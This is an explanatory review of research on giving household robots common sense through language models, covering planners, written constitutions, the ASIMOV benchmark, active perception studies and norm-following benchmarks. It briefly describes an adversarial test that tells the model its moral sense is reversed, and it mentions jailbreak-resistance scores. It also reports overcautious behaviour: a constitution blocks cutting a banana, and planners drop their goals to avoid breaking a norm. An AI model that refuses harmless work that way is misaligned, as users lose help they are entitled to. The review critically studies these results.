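The seven-step plan scores −7 and the eight-step plan scores w − 8, so the planner closes the door whenever w is greater than 1. Bachner and Gamliel report that when they added a small reward, standard planners chose the eight-step plan. They call this test a sketch, and one of its figures looks wrong. They say plan length stayed within 5% of the original, but eight steps is 14% more than seven.

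Here the language model supplies the goal, but the designer chooses w, because a judgement that refrigerator doors should be closed doesn't include how much effort closing them is worth. With w at 100, the robot would take dozens of extra steps to shut a door. Bachner and Gamliel mention the alternative of making the robot close the door when it has taken out a beer and won't need the refrigerator again. That removes the need for w, but if the door jams, the planner will find no plan, so the robot won't deliver the beer either.

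The full system is more automatic. The planner runs first, and if it finds a plan, a language model reviews it as a "common sense supervisor", checking for problems such as a mess the robot would leave behind. A model may not flag such problems unless it is prompted to check for them. If the model finds a problem, it writes a corrected plan, which the system stores and reuses whenever the same starting state and goal come up again.

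This last step loses some of the safety of classical planning, because the published algorithm doesn't send the corrected plan back through the planner for checking. If the language model put "close the refrigerator" before "pick up the beer", the robot would try to execute an impossible plan and would save it for next time. A soft goal avoids this because the planner has to fit the new step into the plan.

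When the planner finds no plan, the system asks the language model what is missing from the description. Bachner and Gamliel deleted the action for starting a microwave, and the language model correctly inferred that the soup could not be heated without it. However, the model might propose an action that the robot cannot perform, which would make the plan formally valid but impossible to carry out.

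The planner's description also limits what the language model can add. A goal of keeping the Lego car intact would have no effect unless the description specified whether the car is intact and which actions change that.

### Screening actions with written rules

A designer can also write the norms down and have a language model check each proposed action against them. Roboticists call such a list of rules a constitution. The term comes from Constitutional AI, a method in which a language model critiques its own answers according to written principles.

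*AutoRT* (Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to supervise a fleet of robots that gathered training data in four office buildings. Over seven months, the robots made about 77,000 attempts at tasks, with one person watching three to five robots at a time. A vision-language model described what was in front of each robot, and a language model proposed things to do with those objects, so nobody had to give each robot a task.

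The constitution had three kinds of permanent rules. Foundational rules adapted the novelist Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, such as the one against harming humans. Safety rules steered the robots away from people, animals, sharp or fragile objects and electrical equipment. Embodiment rules covered the limits of the robot's body, such as having only one arm. A user could add an instruction as guidance.

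The language model's prompt included these rules both when it proposed tasks and when it reviewed its proposals. The review was needed because the proposed tasks didn't always follow the rules. During the review, the model either assigned each task to a method of control or gave a reason for rejecting it. In one case, it rejected a task that needed two hands. Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues also kept conventional safety controls, since even a correct prompt doesn't guarantee that a language model will be safe.

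#### Generating and amending the rules

A short list of rules written by hand will miss many situations. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which models write the rules, starting from photographs of ordinary homes and offices. Gemini suggests a change that would make the scene hazardous, such as adding a chainsaw to a table, and an image generator makes the change. Gemini then lists roles the robot might have in that scene, writes good and bad instructions for each, and writes rules that would prevent the bad ones. One of these rules was "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being".

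This process yields thousands of rules, many nearly the same. The best way to combine them was to go through the list and add a rule to the constitution only if it wasn't already covered and raised no ethical conflict with the rest.

A language model then amends the rules. For each one, it invents a situation in which following the rule would be a mistake and writes an amendment to deal with it. It repeats this until it can't find another counterexample. Asimov's First Law, for instance, would stop a robot surgeon from making an incision, so the amendment allows for minimising harm overall. After about ten rounds, the rules tend to be general and wordy.

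#### Results with and without rules

The ASIMOV benchmark tests whether a model's judgements match people's. Each question describes a situation, sometimes with an image, and an instruction, and the model has to judge whether the instruction is undesirable. Some questions come from the altered photographs and others from hospital records of injuries. A hand-made set requires the model to look at the image, for example to decide between placing paper and placing a finger under an object. The benchmark also includes ethical dilemmas, some based on science fiction. When the model is given a constitution, it judges whether the instruction violates it instead.

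Sermanet and colleagues report a top score of 84.3%, against 58.6% without a constitution, but these figures are averages of two quite different tests. In the normal test, the model simply answers. In the adversarial test, the prompt tells the model that its sense of good and bad is reversed, but that it must still obey its constitution if it has one. A model without a constitution is bound to do badly there. The two tests look like this when separated:

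| Rules given to Gemini 1.5 Pro | Length in characters | Normal test | Adversarial test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| Two rules about what a good person would do, amended once | 929 | 88.8% | 61.3% |
| 32 generated rules | 2,990 | 79.1% | 58.4% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% |

In the normal test, the top-ranked constitution improved on no rules by only about four points. It is about as long as a short novel, and the two-rule version did slightly better. The 32 generated rules did worse than no rules until amendment raised their score. But ten rounds of amendment lowered the score of Asimov's laws from 85.1% to 81.5%. The comparison with no rules is not quite fair because, as Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge, the question about undesirability is more ambiguous than the one about violations.

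When a household robot's model is working normally, most of the common sense comes from the model and relatively little from the rules. Long, specific rules matter more if somebody has tampered with the model. If the tampering reverses the model's sense of good and bad, "do what a good person would do" fails, but a rule against leaving a fenced area can still work because applying it doesn't require that sense.

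The results may also overstate how well the generated rules work. Gemini generated the hazards, wrote the rules and answered the questions, many of which came from the same process as the rules. People labelled about half of the test instructions, but a hazard that Gemini never generated would be missing from both the rules and the questions produced by that process. The injury questions are a better check because they are based on real accidents. On these, six generated rules raised Gemini's score from 89.7% to 94.7%.

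A rule can also make the model's judgement worse. In a live demonstration over video, the model refused to let somebody cut a banana because its constitution protected fragile items. On another occasion, it correctly stopped a knife from being used on a hand, with a violation score of 92%. The score is calculated from the probabilities the model assigns to the answers "true" and "false", so a designer could set how high it must be before the model blocks an action. But changing that threshold wouldn't settle whether a banana counts as fragile. Sermanet and colleagues conclude that a robot can't rely on a constitution alone and needs common sense to interpret it.

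#### Later ASIMOV results

Google DeepMind has since made the benchmark harder. ASIMOV-2.0, introduced in *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), the company's report on that year's robot models, added videos and questions about a particular robot's physical limits. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) found that models performed differently on text than on other kinds of input. Models further trained in step-by-step reasoning followed safety constraints best. According to *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots in use, every leading model in that study violated the constraints at least 30% of the time when it had to combine images, physics and the limits of the robot's body. Those models included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, which have all since been replaced by newer ones.

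In July 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) added ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests how a robot's reasoning model manages safety measures and deals with uncertainty. IT Brief UK reported that the company called its new Gemini Robotics ER 2 its safest robotics model so far on ASIMOV-2.0. That ranking is against the company's earlier models and doesn't show how often the new one still fails.

A much higher number came out in November. *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Gemini 4 Argon reached 99.5% on resistance to jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. This score doesn't measure whether a household robot would refuse harmless requests, such as cutting a banana.

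### Comparing the routes

Added goals are the easiest to inspect. "Refrigerator closed" is a single line that an owner can read and delete, and arithmetic determines how the planner uses it. SayCan's two scores show whether a bad choice came from the language model or from the estimate of success, but not why the language model gave its score. A constitution is readable, but the model makes a new judgement for each verdict under it, and few people would have guessed from the text that those verdicts would protect bananas. The policy that learned from verdicts is the hardest to inspect because its behaviour is spread across the weights of a network, although its designers can reread every label.

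The order is different for computing time. With a trained policy, all calls to the language model happen before the robot starts work. Luu and colleagues' 10,000 comparisons took about ten hours. Bachner and Gamliel's system makes one or two calls for each new problem that the planner can solve, and none when the problem comes up again. Homes rarely return to exactly the same state, though, so this may save fewer calls than it seems to. SayCan scores every skill on its list at every step. Screening takes only one query per action, but the query includes the whole constitution, and one of 300,000 characters would slow each decision considerably.

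A wrong judgement does the most lasting damage in training, where the policy can come to depend on it and will repeat it until somebody retrains the robot. A bad plan in a store of solved problems also persists, but its owner can find and remove it. With SayCan or a constitution, the mistake usually affects one action, though that may be enough to destroy the car. Screening can only stop a robot from doing something wrong, not make it do something right. Each of the seven steps in the beer plan is harmless on its own, so a check that looked at them one at a time would approve them all, and the robot would leave the door open.

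All four routes depend on the robot having the right information about the scene. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) points out that passing a safety check only shows that an action satisfied a certain rule on certain evidence at a certain time. Its example is a robot that has to move a lamp whose cord is caught around the handle of a glass pitcher. A rule against touching the pitcher won't protect it if the robot hasn't noticed the cord. The paper also cites 30 trials of CORE, a system that infers rules from camera images and keeps a four-legged robot within the resulting boundaries. CORE reliably enforced correct boundaries, and its remaining failures came from misreading the situation or misplacing the boundary.

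## How does a robot learn enough about an object to judge it?

Even with the right norm, a robot may dismantle the Lego car if its description of the desk mentions only a "toy". Kwon and colleagues built their 2023 system to fill in such missing details. Theirs is the founding study of the approach, and it used GPT-4 as the language model and InstructBLIP, which is weak by today's standards, as the VLM. The robot works out which facts the judgement depends on, then takes closer photographs to gather them. Roboticists call this active perception, which means moving a camera, an object or the robot itself to gain information needed for a decision.

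### From a list of objects to a decision

Suppose the sports car is half hidden behind a bag. The system then goes through these steps:

1. The VLM describes a photograph of the whole desk. In the experiments, this description was just a list of objects, including "sports car".
2. The language model reasons about how to tidy each object and writes a question about it. For the car, the right action depends on whether somebody built it, so it asks whether the car is made of Lego.
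3. The language model chooses the best camera angle for answering the question from five options: front, back, left, right and top. For the car, it chooses the front.
4. The robot takes a close-up from that angle, and the VLM answers "yes", "no" or "unknown". Here it answers "yes".
5. The system adds the answer to its description and repeats the process for a number of rounds that the designer has set.
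6. The language model reads the description and picks one of five ways to tidy the car. It picks leaving the car as it is.

The commonsense prior already affects step 2 by determining which facts are worth finding out. The prompt includes an instruction to tidy the desk "in a socially appropriate manner" and worked examples. In one example, an apple belongs in the trash if somebody has bitten into it but not if it is whole, so the useful question is whether it is partly eaten. The prompt also restricts the language model to questions that a photograph can answer and forbids asking whether an object is in use. The robot can therefore find out that a charging cable is plugged in, but not that its owner has gone to fetch the phone.

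One answer may not be enough. The "yes" in step 4 doesn't show whether the car is a thousand-piece model or a toddler's twelve-piece toy. The language model correctly inferred that the car must be on display, but the answer didn't make that certain. In another round, the system could have asked about the size of the bricks. However, the number of rounds is fixed, so the system can stop too early for one object and take unnecessary photographs of another.

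The language model picks the angle without seeing the object. It relies on general knowledge, such as the fact that the contents of an opaque mug are visible only from above. Kwon and colleagues report that this made the images 8% more informative.

They also gave the system the correct name of every object, so that the language model wouldn't generate questions about things that weren't there. A robot in a home has to get the names from its own VLM. If the VLM labels the car a box of bricks, the language model will generate a question about whether the box is full, and no later step is designed to catch the mistake.

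### The MessySurfaces dataset

To test the system on many objects, Kwon and colleagues asked 51 people to photograph their own clutter. The resulting dataset, MessySurfaces, contains 308 objects on 70 surfaces, of which 45 are office desks and the rest are tables and counters around the home. Each surface has one photograph, and each object has five close-ups from different angles. The system simulates moving its camera by opening the close-up taken from the chosen angle.

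A language model wrote the five options for each object. It listed five states the object might be in and then an action for each state. These are the options for a cup:

| State of the cup | Action |
|---|---|
| Clean and empty | Leave it as it is |
| Filled with a drink | Put it on a coaster |
| Empty with dried residue | Clean and dry it |
| Filled with pens and office supplies | Organise the supplies |
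| Chipped or cracked | Throw it away |

Five annotators from the United States or the United Kingdom looked at all the photographs of an object and chose an option. The most popular option became the correct answer, and if two options tied, both counted as correct. Kwon and colleagues dropped 16 of the original 324 questions because most annotators thought that no option fitted.

The annotators agreed 67% of the time on average, so for many objects a sizeable minority would have done something else. An answer from the system that was marked wrong may be one that many people would accept.

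The question format also means that accuracy on MessySurfaces mostly measures whether the system recognised the object's state, rather than how well it judged what to do. Each option states the object's condition along with the action. Once a system has established that there is dried residue in the cup, it can pick the one option that mentions residue, with hardly any need to consider which action is appropriate.

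The language model had already made the more interesting judgement when it decided what to do with a cup in each state. Kwon and colleagues also had annotators rate how appropriate these actions were. The average rating was 4.1 out of 5 for all the actions and 4.4 for the correct ones. These ratings are more direct evidence for the commonsense prior than the accuracy scores, though they only cover everyday objects and mostly harmless suggestions.

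### Where the improvement came from

Kwon and colleagues compared the full method with three reduced versions after five rounds of questions. They ran each comparison once with InstructBLIP answering the questions and once with a person answering them to simulate a nearly perfect VLM. The table gives the average of the two.

| Reduced version | What its choice is based on | Lead of the full method |
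|---|---|---|
| No questions | The list of objects | 27.7 points (p < 0.01) |
| No active perception | Answers from the photograph of the whole surface | 6 points (p > 0.05) |
| Factual questions | Answers to questions written without tidying in mind | 5 points (p > 0.05) |

The p-value is the probability of a lead at least this large if the two versions were equally good. Researchers usually want it below 0.05 before they rule out chance.

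The paper's abstract reports an average improvement of 12.9%, which is the mean of these three leads. Most of it comes from the comparison with the version without questions. That version has to choose among five states of a cup given only the word "cup", so it is unsurprising that the full method beats it. The result shows that information about the object helps, but not that the robot needs to move its camera to get that information.

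The version that used only the photograph of the whole surface scored about 22 points higher than the version with no questions, and the version with factual questions scored about 23 points higher. Most of the improvement therefore came from asking anything at all about the object. The paper's two distinctive ideas, letting norms guide the questions and taking closer photographs, each added only 5 or 6 points. Six points is about 18 of the 308 objects. A benefit of that size may well be real, but this experiment can't establish it.

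It is a little puzzling that the close-ups didn't help more, since annotators said on average 68% of the time that they couldn't answer a question from the photograph of the whole surface. The language model may often guess correctly when an answer is missing, because most cups on desks are in one of a few ordinary states. InstructBLIP may also have been bad at reading the close-ups. Kwon and colleagues suspect that these looked unlike the images it was trained on, but further training on MessySurfaces brought no noticeable gain.

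### Eleven objects and a robot arm

Kwon and colleagues also tried the method on a real robot arm, which cleaned two surfaces that they had set up themselves. Their project page shows one as part of a child's playroom and the other as a kitchen. There were 11 objects in total. The robot had their positions in advance, and the scenes were designed to be unambiguous, so this was an easier test than an ordinary desk. The paper gives the accuracies as decimals, which correspond to these numbers of correct choices out of 11:

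| Version | Person answers the questions | InstructBLIP answers the questions |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 8 | 7 |
| No active perception | 7 | 7 |
| Factual questions | 7 | 8 |
| Close-ups always from the front | 9 | 7 |
| Full method | 10 | 8 |
| Person makes the choice | 10 | 10 |

The reported average gain of 15 points is again a mean over the three reduced versions and both ways of answering. When a person answered the questions, the full method got two or three more objects right than the reduced versions. With InstructBLIP, which is what the robot would have had, it got one more right than two of them and tied with the version that asked factual questions. A difference of one object means very little here, because the version with no questions scored 8 under one way of answering and 7 under the other, even though it doesn't use any answers.

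These scores also measure only the system's choice of action, and the robot couldn't carry out every action on the list of options. Its hand-written routines allowed it to leave an object alone, move it to a designated place or discard it. It had no routine for washing a cup or reattaching a loose part, and the prompt allowed the language model to skip any action with no matching routine. In the paper's illustration of one run, the system finds that a banana is partly eaten and then plans to throw it in the recycling bin. Discarding the banana was reasonable, but many households would want it in a different bin.

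### Eight questions about preferences

MessySurfaces doesn't include the preferences of the people who own the objects. To see whether this caused some of the errors, Kwon and colleagues took nine questions on which the system and a person had chosen the same wrong answer. They asked one participant whether a missing preference could explain each error and, if so, which one. The participant thought one could in eight cases. For example, the system had left a slightly dusty keyboard alone, while most annotators wanted it cleaned. The participant's explanation was a preference that no object should show any sign of dirt.

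Kwon and colleagues used one of the eight questions to tune the prompt and tested the other seven with the preference added. They report an average improvement of 86%. The system had got all of these questions wrong before, so this presumably means it now got six right.

Seven questions are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. A standard 95% confidence interval for six successes out of seven is about 42% to over 99%. That interval assumes the questions are independent, but three of them were about dust on two keyboards and a mouse, and all three used the same preference.

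The participant was also probably explaining the annotators' answers rather than describing personal taste. The participant said that dirt was unacceptable on a keyboard but that some dust was fine on a game controller, and each statement fits what most annotators had chosen for that object. Some of the preferences nearly reveal the answer. For a lamp, the system had suggested turning it on if needed, and the added preference was that it is better to keep the light off.

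The study shows that GPT-4 could change its default when the prompt contained a relevant preference. It can't show how often missing preferences cause errors, because Kwon and colleagues chose questions that GPT-4 had answered wrongly. It also doesn't show whether the robot could obtain such preferences from an owner who hadn't already seen the desired answer.

### Why a better VLM still needs to look

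VLMs have improved a great deal since InstructBLIP, and a current model might recognise the Lego car from a photograph that InstructBLIP misread. That only helps if the photograph contains the relevant detail. Bayes' rule makes the limit precise. Suppose the object behind the bag is either a finished model or a toddler's toy. Then

P(model | image) / P(toy | image) = [P(image | model) / P(image | toy)] · [P(model) / P(toy)]

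The last factor is the odds before looking at the image, and the factor in square brackets before it is the evidence in the image. If the bag covers everything except a red bumper, and both cars have red bumpers, the image is equally likely for either car. The evidence is then exactly 1, and the odds don't change. No VLM can change this, because it has only the image.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70% of half-hidden cars on office desks are finished models. The odds that a given car is a finished model are then 0.7 to 0.3, or about 2.3 to 1. The robot moves its camera and sees small bricks and a working steering wheel. If 90% of models and 5% of toys have these, the evidence multiplies the odds by 0.9 / 0.05, or 18. The odds rise to about 42 to 1, and the probability rises from 70% to about 98%.

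A better VLM may still help the robot guess more accurately without moving. It might use other evidence in the image, such as an empty Lego box on the shelf, or have a more accurate estimate of what people keep on office desks. If the guess is good enough, the robot may not need a closer look, which could be another reason the close-ups added so little in the 2023 experiment. But a good guess about cars in general will still be wrong about some, so a robot that never looks closer will take some apart by mistake.

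Liu and Yang (2026), in *Active Perception for Embodied Disambiguation*, distinguish information that is in the scene but missing from the current view from information that only the user has. Moving the camera can supply only the first kind. They add that a user may know something about an object's history or function that its appearance doesn't reveal. A badly built toy car, for instance, could be the first thing the owner's daughter ever made, and a robot could photograph it from every side and still conclude that it belongs in the toy box.

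### Active perception since 2023

Later systems have replaced several of the fixed choices in Kwon and colleagues' design. *I-Perceive* (2026) replaces the list of five angles with a model that takes a few images of a room and a request in words, and outputs a full camera pose, with three numbers for the camera's position and three for its direction. The model learned from pairs of requests and viewpoints in scanned real rooms and simulated ones. The robot can then use views that weren't on the list, such as looking behind the bag from above and slightly to the left.

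*Robot Planning and Situation Handling with Active Perception* (2026) varies the number of rounds instead of fixing it. When the robot needs to check a fact, such as whether a cup is on the table, the system queries a VLM with several wordings of the same question. If the answers disagree, the system treats the fact as uncertain, and the VLM can suggest a better direction to look from. The robot then moves and repeats the check until the VLM confirms that the view is sufficient or the robot reaches its limit on viewpoints. The robot therefore takes fewer photographs when the answer is obvious. Like repeated queries to a judge, the method doesn't help when the VLM's errors are systematic.

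Other robots change the scene as well as the viewpoint. In *ActiveScale* (2026), the robot has to open a drawer to see the object it needs, or tilt its view down to find something under the table. The robot in *Surrogate Uncertainty for Black-box Visual Grounding* (2026) can pick up an object it isn't sure about and hold it in front of the camera for a VLM to check. If the check is inconclusive or indicates a mismatch, the robot asks a person.

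A robot also has to judge whether it is appropriate to gather information this way. A robot that lifts the Lego car by its roof to inspect it may break it before finding out what it is. Opening a bedroom drawer might be fine when looking for socks but wrong when looking for a pen. A commonsense prior would have to cover these inspections too. The five camera angles in the 2023 study posed no such risk because the camera never touched anything.

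#### Looking compared with asking

Liu and Yang tested how much a robot gains by moving its camera when it could ask the user instead. Their robot arm had a camera on its wrist and used Qwen3.7-Plus, a 2026 VLM from Alibaba. At each step, the VLM chose whether to take another view, ask the user a question or select an object. They ran four methods once on each of nine scenarios with books, boxes and medicines, for 36 trials in total.

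The robot that could both move its camera and ask questions found the right object in all nine scenarios. A robot that simply picked something from the initial view was right in two. Two other versions, which could ask questions but not move the camera before choosing, were right in seven. They failed only when the requested medicine was outside the initial view, so all their questions were about the wrong boxes.

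The robot didn't need a closer look to find the right object among those already in view. Looking mainly saved the user from having to answer a question, and it sometimes took many steps. The robot took 16 new views to tell apart two books with the same title. Looking also improved the questions that remained. After reading the labels, the robot could ask about three medicines by name. Without a closer look, one version asked a user with a stomach ache whether they meant "the object on the right with a colorful pattern", which would be little help in choosing a medicine.

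Liu and Yang ran only one trial per method in each scenario, so these numbers can only illustrate the idea. They also deliberately left out cases in which the robot has to combine what it sees with general knowledge. A robot can identify a box just by reading a letter on it, but after seeing that a car is made of Lego, it still needs the norm about finished models to decide what to do with the car.

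Much of the other recent work also measures success by whether the robot finds or moves the right object. *Exploratory, Communicative, and Deployable* (2026) introduces REAL-Bench, a set of 241 simulated household tasks. In 176 of them, the robot has to fetch objects or open and close furniture among distracting alternatives. In the other 65, the instruction is deliberately ambiguous, and the robot should ask a simulated user before it acts. *RobotAgentBench* (2026) includes a room-tidying task in which the robot gets a record of the household and a general request. Its score is the share of relevant objects it touches. The robot doesn't have to grasp them or finish tidying, so it could get full credit for the car even if it knocked the car off the desk.

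*When to Make a Decision* (2026) proposes combining these options in one robot, which would store a confidence level for every object it has seen and decide whether to explore further, inspect an object more closely or ask the user. The paper describes a plan and reports no results. It also does not include the most relevant experiment for household judgement, which would be to repeat the 2023 comparison with current models and enough objects to tell a six-point gain from chance.

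### Turning "tidy" into positions

Once the robot has established that the car should stay and the pens should be put in order, it still has to decide where each pen goes. In *Tidy Up the Table*, Xu and Hsu (2023) surveyed people about what makes a table tidy. Over 90% gave priority to grouping objects of similar type and function, which Xu and Hsu call semantic tidiness. Visual neatness, which they call visual-spatial tidiness, came next. The two can conflict. A pencil belongs next to a notebook because people use them together, but it would line up more neatly with a fork.

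In this system, GPT-4 groups the objects. It receives a list of the objects and their attributes and produces instructions, such as placing one object near another, without coordinates. The system then samples several free spots that fit the instruction, creates an image of the table with the object in each spot, and compares the images using a separate network trained to recognise neatness. It places the object in the spot with the tidiest image.

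Training this network would normally require people to compare thousands of tables. Xu and Hsu avoided this by starting from tidy simulated tables and moving one random object at a time. Each step usually makes the table messier, so an earlier image can count as tidier than a later one. If r̂(I) is the network's score for image I, the predicted probability that image I₁ is tidier than image I₂ is

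P(I₁ tidier than I₂) = exp(r̂(I₁)) / (exp(r̂(I₁)) + exp(r̂(I₂)))

Training adjusts the network so that this probability is high whenever I₁ came earlier. Xu and Hsu took more pairs from the early steps, because one random move visibly spoils a tidy table but makes little difference to a messy one.

Thirty people judged the results on 70 simulated tables. These are the average shares of positive judgements:

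| Method | Semantic tidiness | Visual-spatial tidiness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 chooses exact positions | At most 32% | At most 32% |
| GPT-4 groups objects, system only avoids collisions | 78.2% | 30.1% |
| GPT-4 groups objects, network chooses positions | Over 90% | Over 90% |

GPT-4 grouped objects well but chose poor positions for them. The second and third methods used the same kind of grouping instructions, yet people rated the grouping higher in the third. Xu and Hsu explain that a messy layout makes sensible groups hard to see. Newer language models may be better at choosing positions, so the 32% is weak evidence of what they could do today.

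The neatness score measures only part of what matters on a table. It uses an image from directly above, and Xu and Hsu note that it can encourage stacking because a stacked object disappears from that image. For the same reason, it might favour hiding a small object under a larger one. Its training involved moving whole objects without damaging them, so it could not learn to penalise damage. If the robot took the Lego car apart and laid the bricks in straight rows, the score might well go up. The robot therefore needs to judge what it may do to each object before it uses such a score to arrange them.

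#### Tidiness scores in 2026

Many household benchmarks don't use exact positions. *RoboTidy* (2025), for example, uses photorealistic simulated homes and describes tidying as a list of actions, each pairing an object with the container it should go into. Tidying a desk usually requires more detail, because the keyboard and mouse have to be in usable positions.

In *TidyFlow*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) tackle this problem for Roborock, a household robot company. A VLM first plans which objects should be near each other, and a search program turns each plan into positions where nothing overlaps or hangs over the edge. A second model learns from these layouts to generate new ones directly. Objects often collide in its layouts, so a third model moves them apart in up to three rounds. These corrections raised the share of physically valid layouts from 23% to 89% on general tables and from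 11% to 58% on computer desks, which have stricter requirements. The system generates 32 layouts per table and discards the invalid ones, so 58% may be enough in practice.

It then picks the layout with the highest tidiness score, a weighted average of six properties. To check the score, Qian and colleagues compared it with 47 people's rankings of layouts. The correlation was 0.55, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no relationship, and the score agreed with people on 73% of pairs of layouts.

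The weights seem to be part of the problem. Group organisation has the smallest weight, 0.10, even though most people in Xu and Hsu's survey considered grouping most important. Centring has a weight of 0.20, but there the score matched people's judgements only 50% of the time, no better than chance. Qian and colleagues fixed the weights before the survey, which makes it a fair test of the score, and the results suggest how to improve it. The same score also selected the layouts that TidyFlow learned from, so TidyFlow's lead over rival systems on that score is weaker evidence than the human rankings. Qian and colleagues haven't yet tested the system on a real robot.

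## Do robots follow norms that nobody mentions?

Even a robot that has identified the Lego car and can state the norm about it may not act on that norm. Knowing a norm, judging an action by it and applying it are separate abilities, and a test of one says little about the others. With a queue as the example, the tests look like this:

| Ability | What the model gets | What it should produce |
|---|---|---|
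| Stating a norm | A question about how people behave in queues | "Wait your turn" |
| Judging an action | A picture of a queue and the action "walk to the front" | "Inappropriate" |
| Applying a norm | The same picture and the goal "collect the parcel" | A plan that starts at the end of the queue |

A language model used as a commonsense prior has to apply norms that nobody mentions. A question about queues, or about walking to the front of one, already makes it clear that conduct is the issue. When the instruction is only to collect a parcel, the model has to detect the queue, recognise that it matters, and change a plan that would otherwise have worked.

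Kwon and colleagues' 2023 system had more help than this. Its prompt asked it to tidy in a socially appropriate manner, and the answers in MessySurfaces named the possible states of each object. Its scores therefore measure its judgement when prompted this way and can't show what the robot would have done if told only to tidy the desk.

### Planning without a reminder

NormAct was built to test whether planners apply norms. Zhao and colleagues made 550 simulated scenes, 50 variations on each of eleven everyday tasks. The planner gets a first-person view of the scene and a copy of that view in which every object is numbered. It can choose actions such as picking something up, speaking to somebody or waiting. It plans in up to three rounds and gets a new view after each. Zhao and colleagues checked that every scene has at least one sequence of actions that both reaches the goal and respects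 the norm.

GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro each attempted every scene under three conditions. With no cue, the instruction contains only the goal, such as going to a trash bin across the road. The category cue adds a broad reminder, in this case to follow traffic rules. The specific cue states the rule itself, which is to use the crosswalk.

With no cue, the planners reached the goal in 67.4% of trials and followed the norm in 24.7%. The most common outcome, in 779 of 1,650 trials, was to reach the goal and break the norm. Reminders helped a great deal, although the results varied widely between tasks:

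| Task and norm | No cue | Category cue | Specific cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for directions without interrupting a conversation | 68.7% | 74.0% | 92.7% |
| Ask before taking a friend's drink | 56.0% | 93.3% | 100.0% |
| Speak to a person in the way before taking a toy | 38.0% | 90.0% | 97.0% |
| Cross the road at the crosswalk | 37.3% | 42.7% | 38.7% |
| Walk up to somebody before talking to them | 33.3% | 31.3% | 74.7% |
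| Turn off the faucet after washing hands | 21.3% | 56.7% | 53.3% |
| Wait in the queue | 9.3% | 35.3% | 32.0% |
| Offer a seat to a grandparent first | 7.3% | 32.0% | 49.3% |
| Stay out of a private bedroom | 0.7% | 16.7% | 71.3% |
| Put the mop back after use | 0.0% | 10.7% | 50.0% |
| Wash the dish after eating | 0.0% | 0.0% | 42.7% |
| **All tasks** | **24.7%** | **43.9%** | **63.8%** |

In the two tasks at 0.0%, the planners mopped the floor in 62.7% of trials and ate the bread in 64.7%, but they never put the mop back or washed the dish. Both norms require an extra action after the goal has been reached. Turning off the faucet is similar, and compliance on these three tasks averaged 7%, compared with 31% on the other eight. Bachner and Gamliel's classical planner left the refrigerator door open for the same reason. The language model in their test closed it, but it had been told to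 plan with common sense. In NormAct, the model decides after each round whether the task is complete, and the mopping instruction, as worded, requires only a clean floor.

The bedroom score is harder to interpret. A friend asks for help finding a ball, which is in somebody else's bedroom with the door open. To follow the norm, the planner has to say or point out where the ball is without going in or picking it up. Some people would take the friend's request as permission to fetch it, so the 0.7% score may partly reflect disagreement with the benchmark about the norm.

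Some failures had little to do with norms. Telling the planners to use the crosswalk raised compliance by only 1.4 points, so they probably had trouble working out the route. A planner can also comply by doing nothing. For example, it gets credit for giving way if it never touches the toy. Zhao and colleagues therefore also report joint success, the share of trials in which the planner reaches the goal and follows the norm. Joint success was 20.3% with no cue, 34.5% with the category cue and 50.6% with the specific cue.

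#### Following the norm and missing the goal

Reminders also created a problem in the directions task, where the robot is lost and can see two people talking and another person standing alone. When the instruction said not to interrupt conversations, compliance rose from 68.7% to 92.7%, but the share of trials in which the robot both complied and got directions fell from 56.0% to 42.7%. The share in which it complied but failed to get directions therefore rose from 12.7% to 50.0%. Presumably it often avoided interrupting by not asking anyone.

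Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini label the main cause of each failure. These are the two labels that changed most, as shares of all trials:

| Cause of failure | No cue | Category cue | Specific cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| The planner didn't infer the norm | 47.3% | 32.8% | 12.5% |
| The planner sacrificed the goal or the norm for the other | 6.8% | 18.0% | 21.9% |

Some of this shift comes from the labelling. GPT-4o-mini saw the planner's instructions when it labelled failures, and once these state the rule, it is hard to blame a failure on the planner not inferring it. One of the researchers checked 120 labels and agreed with 97, but could see GPT-4o-mini's answers while checking. The directions task is better evidence of a real trade-off because it relies on outcomes rather than labels.

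### What the planner was missing

A planner that breaks an unmentioned norm may not know the norm, or it may know it and fail to connect it with the scene. To separate these explanations, Zhao and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro three further kinds of help:

- **Scene facts.** A person describes the relevant objects and where they are. For the road, the description says that a marked crossing is visible between the robot and its destination.
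- **Retrieved norms.** A search program takes the instruction, the visible objects and the location, and finds the five closest entries in NormBank, a collection of more than 150,000 norms for everyday situations.
- **A generated cue.** NormPredictor, a small VLM trained for this purpose, looks at the picture and the goal and writes a sentence or two about the scene and the norm.

| Help given to Gemini 3 Pro | Goal reached | Norm followed | Both |
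|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.6% | 21.6% | 19.5% |
| Retrieved norms | 83.6% | 24.5% | 23.1% |
| Category cue | 78.9% | 43.5% | 43.5% |
| Generated cue | 74.2% | 50.2% | 46.0% |
| Scene facts | 67.5% | 67.1% | 50.2% |
| Specific cue | 74.9% | 70.4% | 59.6% |

The scene facts helped almost as much as the rule itself, while the retrieved norms hardly helped. A rough calculation shows what this implies. Suppose that following an unmentioned norm takes three steps: noticing the relevant facts (with probability n), inferring the norm from them (k) and carrying out a plan that respects it (e). Then

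compliance with no help = n · k · e

Giving the model the scene facts removes the need to notice them, which leaves k · e = 0.671. Giving it the specific cue also removes the need to infer the norm, which leaves e = 0.704. Dividing gives k ≈ 0.95 and n ≈ 0.32. On these figures, Gemini 3 Pro nearly always inferred the norm once it had the facts, but noticed the facts by itself only about a third of the time. Using joint success instead gives k ≈ 0.84 and n ≈ 0.39. Noticing what mattered is the main difficulty either way.

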